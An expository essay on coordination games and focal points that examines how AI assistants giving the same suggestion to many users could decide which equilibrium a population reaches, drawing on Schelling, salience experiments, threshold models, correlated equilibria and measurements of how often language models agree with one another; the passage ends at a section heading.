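# AI assistants as shapers of focal points in everyday coordination games

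## Coordination games and focal points

In a coordination game, each person does best by matching what the others do, and more than one match would be stable. The standard example is choosing a side of the road, since driving on the right is safe where everyone else does it and dangerous where everyone else keeps left. People face the same kind of problem when they choose a messaging app or a place to meet. They often match even when they cannot talk beforehand, because one option stands out and each person expects the others to notice it. Game theorists call that option a focal point. A few AI assistants, meaning systems that advise a person who then decides, now answer questions from very large numbers of people, and an option that they all suggest could become focal in the same way. Whether it does depends partly on how people find focal points without help, which economists have studied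 since the 1950s.

### Why payoffs are not enough

In game theory, a game is any situation in which two or more people each choose an action and each person's result depends on everyone's choices. Payoffs are numbers that represent how much each result is worth to each person. Suppose two friends without phones have lost each other in a town, and each can go to the station or the library.

| | Friend 2 goes to the station | Friend 2 goes to the library |
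|---|---|---|
| **Friend 1 goes to the station** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Friend 1 goes to the library** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is Friend 1's payoff and the second is Friend 2's. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of choices from which no one gains by changing only their own choice. Both going to the station is an equilibrium, since a friend who switched to the library would drop from 1 to 0. Both going to the library is an equilibrium for the same reason. Swapping the names of the two places would leave the table unchanged, so the payoffs give no reason to choose one over the other.

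*Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) explains why economists look for equilibria. If everyone believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would want to do something else, which would make the prediction false. This reasoning leaves one possible prediction when a game has a single equilibrium, but when there are several, it rules out only the other outcomes and doesn't determine which equilibrium to predict.

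One might hope that the trouble disappears when one match is plainly better for everybody. Myerson's example shows that it need not. Two people decide whether to approach each other in a friendly or an aggressive way:

| | Player 2 friendly | Player 2 aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 friendly** | 50, 50 | 0, 40 |
| **Player 1 aggressive** | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

Mutual friendliness is an equilibrium (50 beats 40), but so is mutual aggression (20 beats 0). Let *p* be the probability that the other player is friendly. Being friendly then earns 50*p* on average, and being aggressive earns 40*p* + 20(1 − *p*). Friendliness earns more only if *p* is above two-thirds. A player who thinks the other is probably friendly, but puts *p* below two-thirds, should therefore be aggressive, even though both would prefer the friendly outcome.

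Myerson imagines two islands whose inhabitants meet in pairs every day to play this game. On one island people expect friendliness and earn 50, while on the other they expect aggression and earn 20. The payoffs are the same on both islands and the people are equally rational. Anyone on the poorer island who acts friendly gets 0, so nobody has a reason to try it first. Some economists have proposed never predicting an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another. Myerson rejects this because it would hide the cases in which a whole population has settled on the worse one.

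### Schelling's questions

If payoffs do not determine which option people choose, people must be using something else. The economist Thomas Schelling investigated this by sending puzzles to acquaintances and students. In one puzzle, two people have to meet in New York City, but they have not agreed on a place or time and cannot communicate. Schelling reports in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) that more than half of the respondents chose the information booth at Grand Central Station and virtually all chose noon.

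Other puzzles gave less context. When two partners would win a prize by both naming "heads" or both naming "tails", 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails. The agreement rate, which is the probability that two independently drawn answers to the same question are the same, was about three in four, compared with one in two for coin tosses. In a grid of sixteen squares, 24 of 41 people ticked the upper left corner. That choice alone gives an agreement rate of about a third, compared with one in sixteen for random choice. When people were asked to write any positive number, two-fifths wrote 1.

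Schelling thought that a focal point had to be unique as well as prominent. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who went to the house all met, while the four who went to crossroads each picked a different one. On a map with three similar houses, someone who goes to a house has a one-in-three chance of finding their partner there, even though houses may well be more eye-catching than crossroads in general. A person who realises this will look for a feature that occurs only once.

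The option that stands out also varies from person to person. In an interview with Region Focus (2005), a magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Schelling recalled that many of his respondents were students, since he was teaching at Yale at the time. Most male students in New England attended men's colleges and most female students attended women's colleges, so couples needed somewhere to meet for dates. Grand Central was an obvious answer for them, but it might not be for a visitor from Osaka.

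Schelling called the sample unscientific, and it had no comparison group that answered the same questions without trying to match. Heads might have been the most common answer simply because people like to say "heads", in which case the respondents would have coordinated by accident.

### Picking and matching

Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden made that comparison in *The Nature of Salience* (1994). They distinguished three levels of salience, the degree to which an option stands out among its alternatives. An answer has primary salience if it comes to a person's own mind. Someone told to write down any year, for example, may think of their birth year. An answer has secondary salience if the person expects it to come to the other player's mind. It has Schelling salience if it stands out when both players look for a rule for matching. The current year is a good candidate because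 anyone can think of the rule "write this year", and it gives everyone the same answer.

Geurts (2015) reproduces the instructions and main results in *Common salience*. One group of participants could respond however they wished. Participants in the other group learned that each had a random partner in the room, who would remain anonymous, and that the objective was to give the same answer as that partner.

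| Question | Most common answer among pickers | Most common answer among matchers | Share of pickers who gave the matchers' favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flower | Rose, 35.2% | Rose, 66.7% | 35.2% |
| Any colour | Blue, 38.6% | Red, 58.9% | 33.0% |
| Any year | 1971, 8.0% | 1990, 61.1% | 6.8% |
| Any positive number | 7, 11.4% | 1, 40.0% | 4.5% |

The matchers answered differently from the pickers, so they were not only reporting their own first thoughts. The difference was largest on the question about years. Two pickers would have agreed on a year in at most about 6 percent of pairings, and two matchers in at least 38 percent. The matchers had converged on 1990, the year of the experiment.

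Secondary salience is enough to explain the flower question, because roses come to mind most often and people say "rose" knowing that. The number question is harder to explain this way, because hardly any pickers wrote 1. It looks more like Schelling's rule-finding, with 1 as the first positive number. But a person might also write 1 because they mistakenly believe most others would think of it first. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* that the 1994 experiment could not separate secondary from Schelling salience.

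Ballestero and colleagues repeated the basic design with open-ended questions, such as naming a city, and added a group rewarded for answering differently from their partner. People agreed 31 percent of the time when rewarded for matching and 4 percent when rewarded for differing. This confirms the main finding of 1994, that people change their answers when they need to match someone else's. But more than two in three pairs failed to match even when rewarded for it, so Grand Central Station is not typical of how well strangers coordinate. Language models answering the same questions as players matched more often than people did.

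### Guessing about others or reasoning as a team

Geurts discusses an argument by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert about why it is puzzling that focal points work for rational people. The fact that roses come to both our minds does not in itself give me a reason to say "rose". I should say it only if I have reason to think you will, and the same is true for you. Each of us needs a reason that only the other's choice could provide, so the regress never ends. Geurts replies that Gilbert's standard of rationality is too strict, because people reason within limits and can sensibly take each other's limits into account.

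Cognitive hierarchy theory turns this reply into a model in which the regress ends with players who pick whatever appeals to them, without thinking about their partner. Players one level up expect some people to do this and choose what they believe most of them would pick. Players at higher levels respond to the levels below them. Coordination succeeds when enough people share a correct idea of what someone would pick without thinking about their partner.

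In team reasoning, a player asks which rule would serve both players if both followed it, then follows that rule as a member of the pair. In the usual economic account, each individual instead works out a best response to what others are likely to do.

For many questions the two accounts predict the same answer. Their predictions differ when the option people like to pick is not the one a good rule would single out, for instance when a list of famous capitals includes one obscure town. Layered guessing favours the most popular capital. A team reasoner may prefer the town, because the rule "choose the odd one out" identifies exactly one place.

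*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments that tested the accounts against each other. One strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Dutch participants saw the list Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon, Madrid. Only 17 percent guessed that another person would pick Mannheim, but 44 percent chose it when the aim was to match. English participants saw Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague, Rome. Of these participants, 51 percent guessed that another person would pick Paris, and 61 percent chose it when the aim was to match, rather than choosing Calais, the odd one out. Bardsley and colleagues took this as a sign of skill, since a large majority within each place had found the same way of reasoning. But the two groups saw different lists, so these two examples don't show whether the people or the options made the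 difference.

Later experiments give team reasoning some further support but also show its limits. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, tested a more conventional explanation, that players respond as if their partner chose at random, and the results did not fit it. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, used games with three equilibria, two of which were mirror images of each other. Players who aim for one of the mirror-image equilibria may choose different ones and fail to coordinate, so the third can be the best choice for the team even if it pays less. People reasoned as a team more readily when the third equilibrium also divided the money more equally, and less readily when both of the others would have paid everyone more.

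Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), however, found in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* that people can fail to coordinate on the odd one out when nobody points it out, even if they are able to recognize it. They offered students in San Diego $5 for matching a partner on one of three names. The names were on cards that the students had shuffled, so they could not coordinate by taking the first one. When the names were the little-known presidents James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce and the Chinese city Tianjin, 64 percent chose Tianjin. When they were Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai, the choices spread almost evenly, and pairs matched no more often than they would by chance. Replacing Shanghai with Tianjin gave much the same result, with only 22 percent choosing Tianjin. The students could tell which name was different, since 92 percent picked Shanghai when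 the task was to match on the odd one out.

This result seems to me the most useful for what follows because it describes a common situation. Everyday choices usually include several well-known options, and an available rule that would lead people to the same one may go unused. An outside hint would then make coordinating much easier.

### When many players ask the same assistant

Schelling gave an example of such a hint. A couple who have lost each other in a department store see a conspicuous sign on which the management suggests that separated customers meet at the information booth. The sign solves their problem, whether or not they would have chosen the booth themselves. Schelling wrote that "beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their signal". Such a hint can also coordinate parties who each prefer a different match, as in bargaining. Myerson adds that coordinating people's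 expectations is one of the basic functions of political leadership, so whoever puts up the sign has a kind of power.

An AI assistant that many players consult before choosing would be a shared adviser, meaning a single source of advice for people whose choices affect one another. If it names the same restaurant, asking price or route to all of them, it might coordinate them as the sign does in the store. But the store's customers can see that the sign is there for everyone, whereas a conversation with an assistant is private. A user does not automatically know whether the others asked, what answer they got or whether they intend to follow it. Many experiments also test AI agents, which make the choice on someone's behalf, so their results may not apply to people who receive advice and can ignore it.

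The potential audience is large. In 2026, according to CTV News, OpenAI announced that it had passed one billion active users, less than four years after it launched ChatGPT. It had reached 900 million weekly users in late February. The billion includes people who want an essay corrected or some code written, so it is only an upper bound on the number who ask OpenAI's models for advice. For any one coordination game, the worldwide total matters less than the share of users among the people who have to match, which may range from almost everyone in a university class to almost no one in a village market.

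## How a shared suggestion can decide which equilibrium is reached

Suppose each resident of a town uses one of two messaging apps, A or B, and can reach only people on the same app. An exchange is worth *a* to each person if they are on A and *b* if they are on B. Everyone using A is an equilibrium, and so is everyone using B. An AI assistant that suggests A to many residents might lead the whole town to use A, but only if enough of them follow the suggestion.

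### How many people are enough

Let *p* be the share of residents on A. A resident who contacts a random other resident earns *ap* on average with A and *b*(1 − *p*) with B. A is therefore the better choice when

*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*).

The right-hand side is the tipping threshold, the share of a population that must choose an option before it becomes the best choice for everyone else. The threshold for A is one-third if A is worth 2 and B is worth 1, and one-half if they are worth the same.

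*Contagion* (Morris, 2000) generalises the threshold to games in which people who fail to match also earn something. The threshold for choosing A is the loss from choosing A when the other person chooses B, divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from choosing B when the other person chooses A. In the earlier game about friendly and aggressive behaviour, a friendly player who meets an aggressive one gets 0 instead of 20, and an aggressive player who meets a friendly one gets 40 instead of 50. The threshold for friendliness is therefore 20/(20 + 10), or two-thirds, as before.

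Now let everyone in the town start on B, and let an assistant begin to suggest A to residents who ask which app to use. The share of residents whom it moves is

*s* = *u* × *f* × *r*,

where *u* is the share who consult the assistant, *f* is the following rate (the share of advised people who do what the advice says) and *r* is the probability that the assistant names A. Here are two cases with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1.

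| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share who consult the assistant (*u*) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Following rate (*f*) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Probability that it names A (*r*) | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Share moved to A (*s*) | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Average payoff from using A | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Average payoff from using B | 0.79 | 0.64 |

In Case 1, the residents who switched earn 0.42 and would earn 0.79 by going back, so B persists. In Case 2, A's share has passed the one-third threshold, so the residents still on B gain by switching. Each switch makes A more attractive to the rest, until the whole town uses it. Since *f* and *r* cannot exceed 1, *s* cannot exceed *u*, so an assistant that fewer than a third of the residents consult cannot move the town to A on its own, however persuasive it is.

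The formula treats each user's answer as a separate draw, which can be misleading. Suppose half the town consults the assistant, 80 percent of those users follow its suggestion, and the assistant names A half the time. If it draws a new answer for each user, about 20 percent of the town moves to A, and B remains the equilibrium. If it gives every user the same answer, then half the time 40 percent of the town moves to A, and A replaces B. Measurements of how often models agree with themselves and with one another are therefore useful for more than estimating the average value of *r*.

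The share of people who follow a suggestion also varies, because it depends on what they expect of each other. Suppose half the town consults an assistant that suggests A to 90 percent of them. If all of these people follow the suggestion, 45 percent of the town uses A, and each of them was right to follow. If none of them follow it, anyone who tried A alone would find nobody there. Both patterns are equilibria. In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) call equilibria in which players ignore the advice "babbling" equilibria. A suggestion thus creates a new coordination problem over whether to follow it, and people's beliefs about other users help determine the outcome.

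### Populations without a settled convention

A new university class has no app in common yet. Suppose that A and B are equally good, so that the threshold is one-half, and that students who don't act on a suggestion to use A split evenly between the two. The share on A is then

*s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = 1/2 + *s*/2,

which is above one-half for any positive *s*. If students then switch to whichever app serves them better, all of them end up on A. The assistant in Case 1, which could not move the settled town, would put 60.5 percent of this class on A at the start.

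That figure assumes that the students who received the suggestion B ignored it. If they followed it at the same rate, the assistant would send 21 percent of the class to A and 9 percent to B. The rest would split evenly, bringing the total on A to 56 percent. When the assistant answers students separately like this, it favours A only if it names A more than half the time. Random variation can also hide a very small push. In a class of 1,000 students who choose at random, the share on A is typically one or two percentage points away from half, but an *s* of 1 percent adds only half a point.

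If A is worth twice as much as B, an evenly split class is already past A's threshold and will settle on A without help. An assistant could still lead the class to B, the worse app. B's threshold is two-thirds, which the class reaches if a third of the students follow the assistant's suggestion to use B and the rest stay evenly split. In a town where everyone already used A, two-thirds would have to follow the suggestion.

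Shared suggestions should therefore matter most where habits have not formed, such as among newcomers, with a new technology or at a one-off event. The San Diego students who split almost evenly among Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai had no habit to follow, so a hint that reached only some of them could have made one name the best choice for all of them.

### Leaving a bad equilibrium

A settled convention can also be worse for everybody than the alternative, as on the poorer of Myerson's two islands. Game theorists illustrate this with the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, but either can catch a hare alone.

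| | Hunter 2 hunts stag | Hunter 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1 hunts stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Hunter 1 hunts hare** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Hunting stag earns 3*p* on average, where *p* is the probability that the other hunter also hunts stag. Hunting hare always earns 2, so stag is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds. The game about friendly and aggressive behaviour is also a stag hunt, with the same threshold.

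Both hunting stag is the payoff-dominant equilibrium because it gives each player a higher payoff than both hunting hare. Both hunting hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium because hare is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to do either (an expected payoff of 2, against 1.5 for stag). In the messaging town, A has both properties. In the stag hunt, each equilibrium has only one of them, which makes the better outcome hard to reach.

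In a large population of hare hunters who meet at random, an assistant has to get more than two-thirds of them to switch to hunting stag. If 80 percent consult it, 80 percent of those follow its suggestion, and it suggests stag 80 percent of the time, only 51 percent switch, which is too few. If all three rates rise to 90 percent, 73 percent switch, which is enough. Two hunters who each know that the other has received the same suggestion can switch more easily, because each only needs to be more than two-thirds sure that the other will follow it.

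Experiments show that suggestions can help people reach a better equilibrium. *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game* (Chaudhuri, Zhou and colleagues, 2006) reports that most participants in a stag hunt failed to reach the better equilibrium when nobody assigned them an action, but most reached it when somebody did.

Advice from another player may be less credible. The game theorist Robert Aumann conjectured that in one variant of the stag hunt, players learn nothing from an agreement to play for the better outcome. In the game about friendly and aggressive behaviour, for example, a player who intends to be aggressive earns 40 against a friendly partner and only 20 against an aggressive one, so they would promise friendliness as readily as an honest player. But when Charness tested the conjecture in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, players coordinated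 well if the sender chose a message before an action, and mostly failed without communication. An AI assistant that only advises does not play the game, so it lacks a player's motive to mislead, although its provider may have other interests.

### People with different thresholds

Residents of a real town would value the apps differently. Someone who gets 1 from A and 3 from B should switch to A only when three-quarters of the others are on it. Someone else may prefer A so strongly that they would use it even if almost no one else did. Granovetter (1978) studied such populations in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, with a possible riot as the example. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must join before that person will.

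Suppose 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the crowd is almost identical, but the riot ends with one rioter because everyone else joins only once at least two people are rioting.

A suggestion could fill such a gap. If an adviser persuaded any one other person in the second crowd to join, there would be two rioters, which is enough for both people with threshold 2, and everyone else would follow in turn. A suggestion that moved 1 percent of the crowd would therefore lead the whole crowd to riot.

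Granovetter's model also covers smoother distributions of thresholds. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. If a share *x* has joined at one moment, *F*(*x*) will have joined at the next, and the process stops where *F*(*x*) = *x*. Granovetter modeled 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied the standard deviation, a measure of their spread. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the final number of rioters gradually increases to about six. Just beyond that, it jumps to nearly 100.

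Now suppose an assistant persuades a random share *s* of people to join regardless of what others do. The next share is then *s* + (1 − *s*)*F*(*x*). With an average threshold of 25 percent and a standard deviation of 10 points, fewer than one person in 100 joins without the assistant. If it persuades 3 percent of a large population, the process stops at about 5 percent. If it persuades 4 percent, nearly everyone joins. If everybody had a threshold of exactly 25 percent, the assistant would have to persuade 25 percent before anyone else joined.

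The average threshold is therefore not enough to predict the effect of a suggestion, and chance may matter as much as the advice. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city where thresholds from 0 to 99 percent are equally common. He calculated that more than half of the crowds would produce no rioter or just one, even though everyone would riot in a crowd with exactly the city's mix. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that real cascades may be less fragile, because a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the result less sensitive to the exact mix of thresholds. Users who try an option because an assistant mentioned it might supply some of that randomness.

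### People who respond only to their contacts

Most people care which app their family and colleagues use, but hardly care what the rest of the town uses. Morris studied when an option can spread from a finite group to everyone in an infinite population where each person responds only to a limited set of neighbours.

With the same payoffs, whether an option spreads can depend on how people are connected. If A is again worth 2 and B is worth 1, a person switches to A once a third of their neighbours use it. When people stand in a line and each has two neighbours, one neighbour on A is enough, so two adjacent users eventually convert the whole line. On a square grid where each person has four neighbours, an option can spread to everyone from a finite group only if its threshold is at most a quarter. A's threshold is higher, so it stops spreading. If people on the grid also respond to their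 diagonal neighbours, each has eight neighbours, the limit rises to three-eighths, and A can spread to everyone.

Morris proved that this limit is never above one-half in any network. If people adopt an option only when more than half of their neighbours have, it cannot spread to everyone from a finite group. Stag hunting needs two-thirds, so a few hunters persuaded by an assistant would not lead everyone else to switch. The assistant would have to reach a large part of the population directly. The same result implies some protection against bad advice, since a small group of users could not spread the worse app by example once everybody was on A.

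A close-knit group can keep its convention when the people around it switch to another. If every member of a group uses B and has more than two-thirds of their contacts inside the group, B remains each member's best choice even if everyone outside uses A. The two conventions can then coexist for as long as the contacts stay the same.

Close-knit groups may also be the easiest to tip, if their members consult the same assistant. In Case 1, half the town consulted it, and it moved 21 percent of residents. If 90 percent of the students at the local university consult it, with the same values of *f* and *r*, it moves 38 percent of them. That is enough to bring A into use among students who mostly contact each other, while the rest of the town stays on B.

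In *Random utility coordination games on networks*, Pęski (2025) simulated about 60,000 people, each with roughly 120 neighbours. Thirty percent always chose an option, 30 percent never did, and the other 40 percent chose it only if enough of their neighbours did. When neighbours were random members of the population, the option's share could settle at either 30 or 70 percent, whether the conditional group needed 40 or 55 percent of their neighbours to choose it. If they needed 40 percent, a suggestion that raised the share from 30 percent to just above 40 could have changed the long-run outcome.

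On a city-like grid, where people who live near each other share many neighbours, the starting point mattered much less. The share nearly always settled at about 70 percent if the conditional group needed 40 percent of their neighbours, and usually at about 30 percent if they needed 55 percent. In such a city, a temporary push would often have no lasting effect, because the local process leads to the same share with or without it.

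### Recommendations that people want to follow

A single suggestion is enough when everyone needs to do the same thing. But two drivers approaching a crossing on different roads need different advice, because each wants to go if the other waits and both want to avoid a crash. *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light* (Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues, 2024) describes a traffic light as a device that recommends an action to each driver. It shows green to one and red to the other, and both are willing to obey.

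Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gives the general definition. A chance device picks a combination of actions, with probabilities the players know, and suggests to each player only that player's part. The result is a correlated equilibrium if no player would do better by ignoring their suggestion while everyone else follows theirs.

Duffy and Feltovich used a game in which each of two players either presses on or gives way:

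| | Player 2 presses on | Player 2 gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 presses on** | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
| **Player 1 gives way** | 3, 9 | 7, 7 |

Suppose the device picks one of three combinations with equal probability: only Player 1 presses on, only Player 2 presses on, or both give way. A player advised to press on knows that the other was advised to give way, so following earns 9 and deviating earns 7. For a player advised to give way, the other is equally likely to have been advised to do either. Following earns 3 or 7, which averages 5, and deviating earns 0 or 9, which averages 4.5. Each player therefore does better by following, provided they expect the other to follow. They earn 6⅓ each on average, compared with 6 if a public coin toss decided who presses on. In the experiment, people followed these recommendations 73 percent of the time.

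The extra third of a point depends on privacy. A player who knew that the other would give way would always press on, so the players would never reach the outcome in which both get 7 points. Private conversations with an assistant could in principle provide this gain, which a sign in a department store cannot, as long as the users know how the assistant chooses its suggestions.

Aumann's definition also shows when people should disregard an inconsistent assistant. Suppose everyone in the messaging town asks for advice, and the assistant draws each answer separately, naming A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. If the others obey, a resident who hears "B" earns 0.3 by following the advice and 1.4 by choosing A, so these suggestions are not a correlated equilibrium. They would be if the assistant gave everyone the same answer, even if that answer were B.

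Engineers use the idea to coordinate parties they cannot command. *Noncooperative Virtual Queue Coordination via Uncertainty-Aware Correlated Equilibria* (2026) applies it to airlines in a virtual queue, where a coordinator recommends actions that the airlines are free to ignore. *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure* (2026) shows how a coordinator can search for the correlated equilibrium that is best for the system as a whole. Both methods require the coordinator to know what each party wants. *Actively Learning to Coordinate in Convex Games via Approximate Correlated Equilibrium* (Fang, Deshwal and Yu, 2025) relaxes this requirement by having the coordinator ask players how much they would gain by deviating. An assistant that answers each user's question in isolation does not check whether users would gain by deviating from its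 suggestions.

A forecast can have the same effect as a recommendation. Geiger, Besserve and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinating users of shared facilities via data-driven predictive assistants and game theory*, studied assistants that predict how crowded a place will be and users who plan around those predictions. They proved that, under some assumptions about what users know and care about, users' choices form an equilibrium if they trust the forecast and it comes true. In the messaging town, "everyone will use A" and "everyone will use B" would both come true if the residents believed them, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one forecast to the other. An assistant that learned from the town's past would predict B and help preserve it, and as Geiger and colleagues note, equilibria can be inefficient.

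### When advice changes nothing

A suggestion can't decide which equilibrium is reached in a game that has only one. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players can each cooperate or defect. With Aumann's payoffs, they get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 6 and leaves the other with 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. If both players already see this, they learn nothing from advice to defect. Both would be better off if they both followed advice to cooperate, but each gains by ignoring it, and gains most when the other follows it.

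Duffy and Feltovich tested advice of this kind in the game about pressing on and giving way. In one version, 80 percent of the time the device suggested that both players give way, and otherwise it suggested that only one of them press on. Players who always obeyed would have earned an average of 6.8 each, more than in the correlated equilibrium above. But when a player is told to give way, there is an eight-ninths chance that the other player has been told the same. If the other player obeys, pressing on earns an average of 8, compared with about 6.6 for giving way. The outcomes did not differ significantly from those of people who received no recommendations.

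People who design advice can overlook whether others have a reason to follow it. Anufriev and colleagues asked participants to write recommendations for computer players that obeyed only when it was in their interest. When the two players wanted to match but preferred different matches, 79 percent of participants found the best possible recommendations. In the prisoner's dilemma only 37 percent did, and many kept recommending cooperation. Designers of an AI assistant could make the same mistake by having it recommend what would be best if everyone obeyed.

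Advice can also appear more influential than it is. Kuang, Weber and Dana (2007), in *How effective is advice from interested parties?*, had pairs choose among three options that paid each player 6, 5 or 4 if they matched. When neutral advisers recommended the option worth 6, 95 percent of players chose it, but most would probably have done so anyway. In the formula for *s*, the rate at which people follow advice should count only those who would otherwise have chosen something else.

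Advice to choose the option worth 5 is a better test. A player who expects the other to follow it earns 5 by following and nothing by choosing the option worth 6, whereas a player in a prisoner's dilemma always gains by ignoring advice to cooperate. The advice can therefore keep both players at an outcome that neither prefers. Kuang and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which the experimenters recommended an equilibrium that was worse for everyone, and 48 and 31 percent of players followed the recommendation.

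## Why different users get the same suggestion

In the messaging town, an assistant that named A half the time could replace B only if it gave everyone the same answer. Real assistants fall somewhere between giving everyone the same answer and drawing an independent one for each user. Two users may get the same suggestion because they used the same model or similar ones. Researchers have measured this agreement most precisely with one-word answers to artificial questions, and only recently with the kind of advice people actually request.

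### How often two answers match

An AI assistant runs on a language model, a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the system draws one. A company typically serves the same few models to all its customers. People who type the same question may therefore get answers drawn from the same probabilities, even though they don't see each other's conversations.

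Suppose a model that recommends a restaurant names Luigi's with probability 0.7, the Red Lion with probability 0.2 and the Station Café with probability 0.1. Two users match if both draw the same name, so the agreement rate is the sum of the squared probabilities:

0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54.

They hear the same name slightly more than half the time, and when they do, it is nearly always Luigi's.

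A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely option. At temperature *T*, the system raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the restaurant's name were a single token, a temperature of 0.5 would change the probabilities to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and the agreement rate would rise to 0.83. A temperature of 2 would change them to 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, and the rate would fall to 0.39. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability that a user gets Luigi's approaches 1, and so does the agreement rate.

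For users of two different models, the agreement rate is found by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each answer and adding the results. If the first model gives Luigi's a probability of 0.7, the Red Lion 0.2 and the Station Café 0.1, and the second gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the rate is 0.14 + 0.14 + 0.01 = 0.29. The models are equally consistent, but their users often end up in different restaurants.

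The agreement rate also limits *r*, the probability that the assistant names a particular option. The rate is the sum of the answers' squared probabilities. Each square is at most that answer's probability times the largest probability, so the sum can't exceed the largest probability. The sum includes the square of the largest probability, so the largest probability can't exceed the square root of the sum. With an agreement rate of 0.58, for example, the most likely answer has a probability between 0.58 and 0.76. With a rate of 0.14, its probability is at most 0.37.

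### Copies of one model compared with people

The agreement rates in that example come from an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues. The first section covered only its human participants, but the experiment also tested language models as players, not as advisers to people. In November 2025, 301 people in the United States answered 12 open questions, naming an athlete, a car manufacturer, a city, a colour, a disease, a flower, a food, a geometric shape, a letter, a month, a positive number and a character trait. One group only had to give valid answers. Two other groups could earn an extra dollar, either for matching a random partner or for differing from one. The researchers also put each question to 16 models 50 separate times under each instruction, collecting 28,800 answers.

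| Average agreement rate | Give any valid answer | Match your partner | Differ from your partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Models adjusted to the instructions in the same direction as people did, but agreed more often under all three instructions. This higher agreement helped them when they had to match but hurt them when they had to differ. For instance, employers who all screen applicants with AI agents may do better if the agents judge applicants differently from one another.

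The first column is closest to ordinary advice, because people who ask an assistant for a restaurant rarely mention that they need to choose the same one as others. The models' answers in that column varied little. Fifty people gave about 19 different answers to a typical question, while 50 copies of Claude Sonnet 4 gave fewer than two.

Competition between providers would only partly reduce how often users get the same suggestion. If half the users had one model and half had another, the average rates in the table would imply an agreement rate of 0.5 × 58 + 0.5 × 36 = 47 percent. Even if every user had a different model, the rate would be 36 percent, more than twice the rate for people.

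The other difference in the instructions was that models were told to think thoroughly when they had to match or differ, but not when they could give any valid answer. When Ballestero and colleagues added this instruction to the second case for the 14 models still available, agreement between copies fell from 57 to 45 percent, and agreement between different models fell from 35 to 26 percent. Some of the agreement therefore came from quick answers, but most of the gap between models and people remained.

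Agreement rates also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Google's Gemma 3 27B stayed at 92 or 93 percent under every instruction, including the one to differ. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 65 percent with a free choice to 11 percent when told to differ.

Most models did more than repeat a habitual answer when they had to match a partner. Their written reasoning was mostly about what the partner would think of, or which option was unique in some way. The number 1 made up only 6 percent of the models' free choices but 79 percent of their answers when they had to match. An assistant might therefore give better advice if the user explains that they are trying to meet someone, because the model can then look for a focal point instead of naming the first option that comes up.

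### Attempts to make the answers vary

Ballestero and colleagues tried several ways of changing how much the models agreed, including running ten of them at the lowest and highest temperatures each allowed. As the formula predicts, agreement between copies rose at the lowest temperature and fell at the highest, under all three instructions. But even at the highest temperature, the models were better than people at matching and worse at differing.

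Models gave the same answers even though most could produce many alternatives. When the researchers asked for 100 valid answers, or for every letter or month, most models listed all or nearly all of them. The researchers then told each model to pick one answer from its own list at random. Copies of the same model agreed 12 percent of the time and different models 3 percent, compared with 26 and 8 percent when the same models were simply told to differ. Truly random picks from identical lists would have agreed only about 2 percent of the time, so the models still favoured some answers. A provider could use a similar procedure to spread its users across many options, although this would make the assistant less useful to those who need to meet.

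The researchers also told the models to answer as people with the same gender, age, occupation, ethnicity and education as 50 human participants. This brought agreement closer to the human level, but the models still did much worse than people when they had to differ. When two different models were paired, the personas made it harder for them to match and no easier for them to differ.

This is only a rough test of personalisation, because a person's occupation is a poor guide to which letter of the alphabet they would name. An assistant that knows where a user lives, what they can afford and what they bought last month has much better reasons to vary its suggestions. But most of that information may make no difference to some questions, such as which messaging app to install.

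Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy had even less effect. Agreement rose by about two percentage points among models that had to match and fell by about two among those that had to differ.

### Why different companies' models agree

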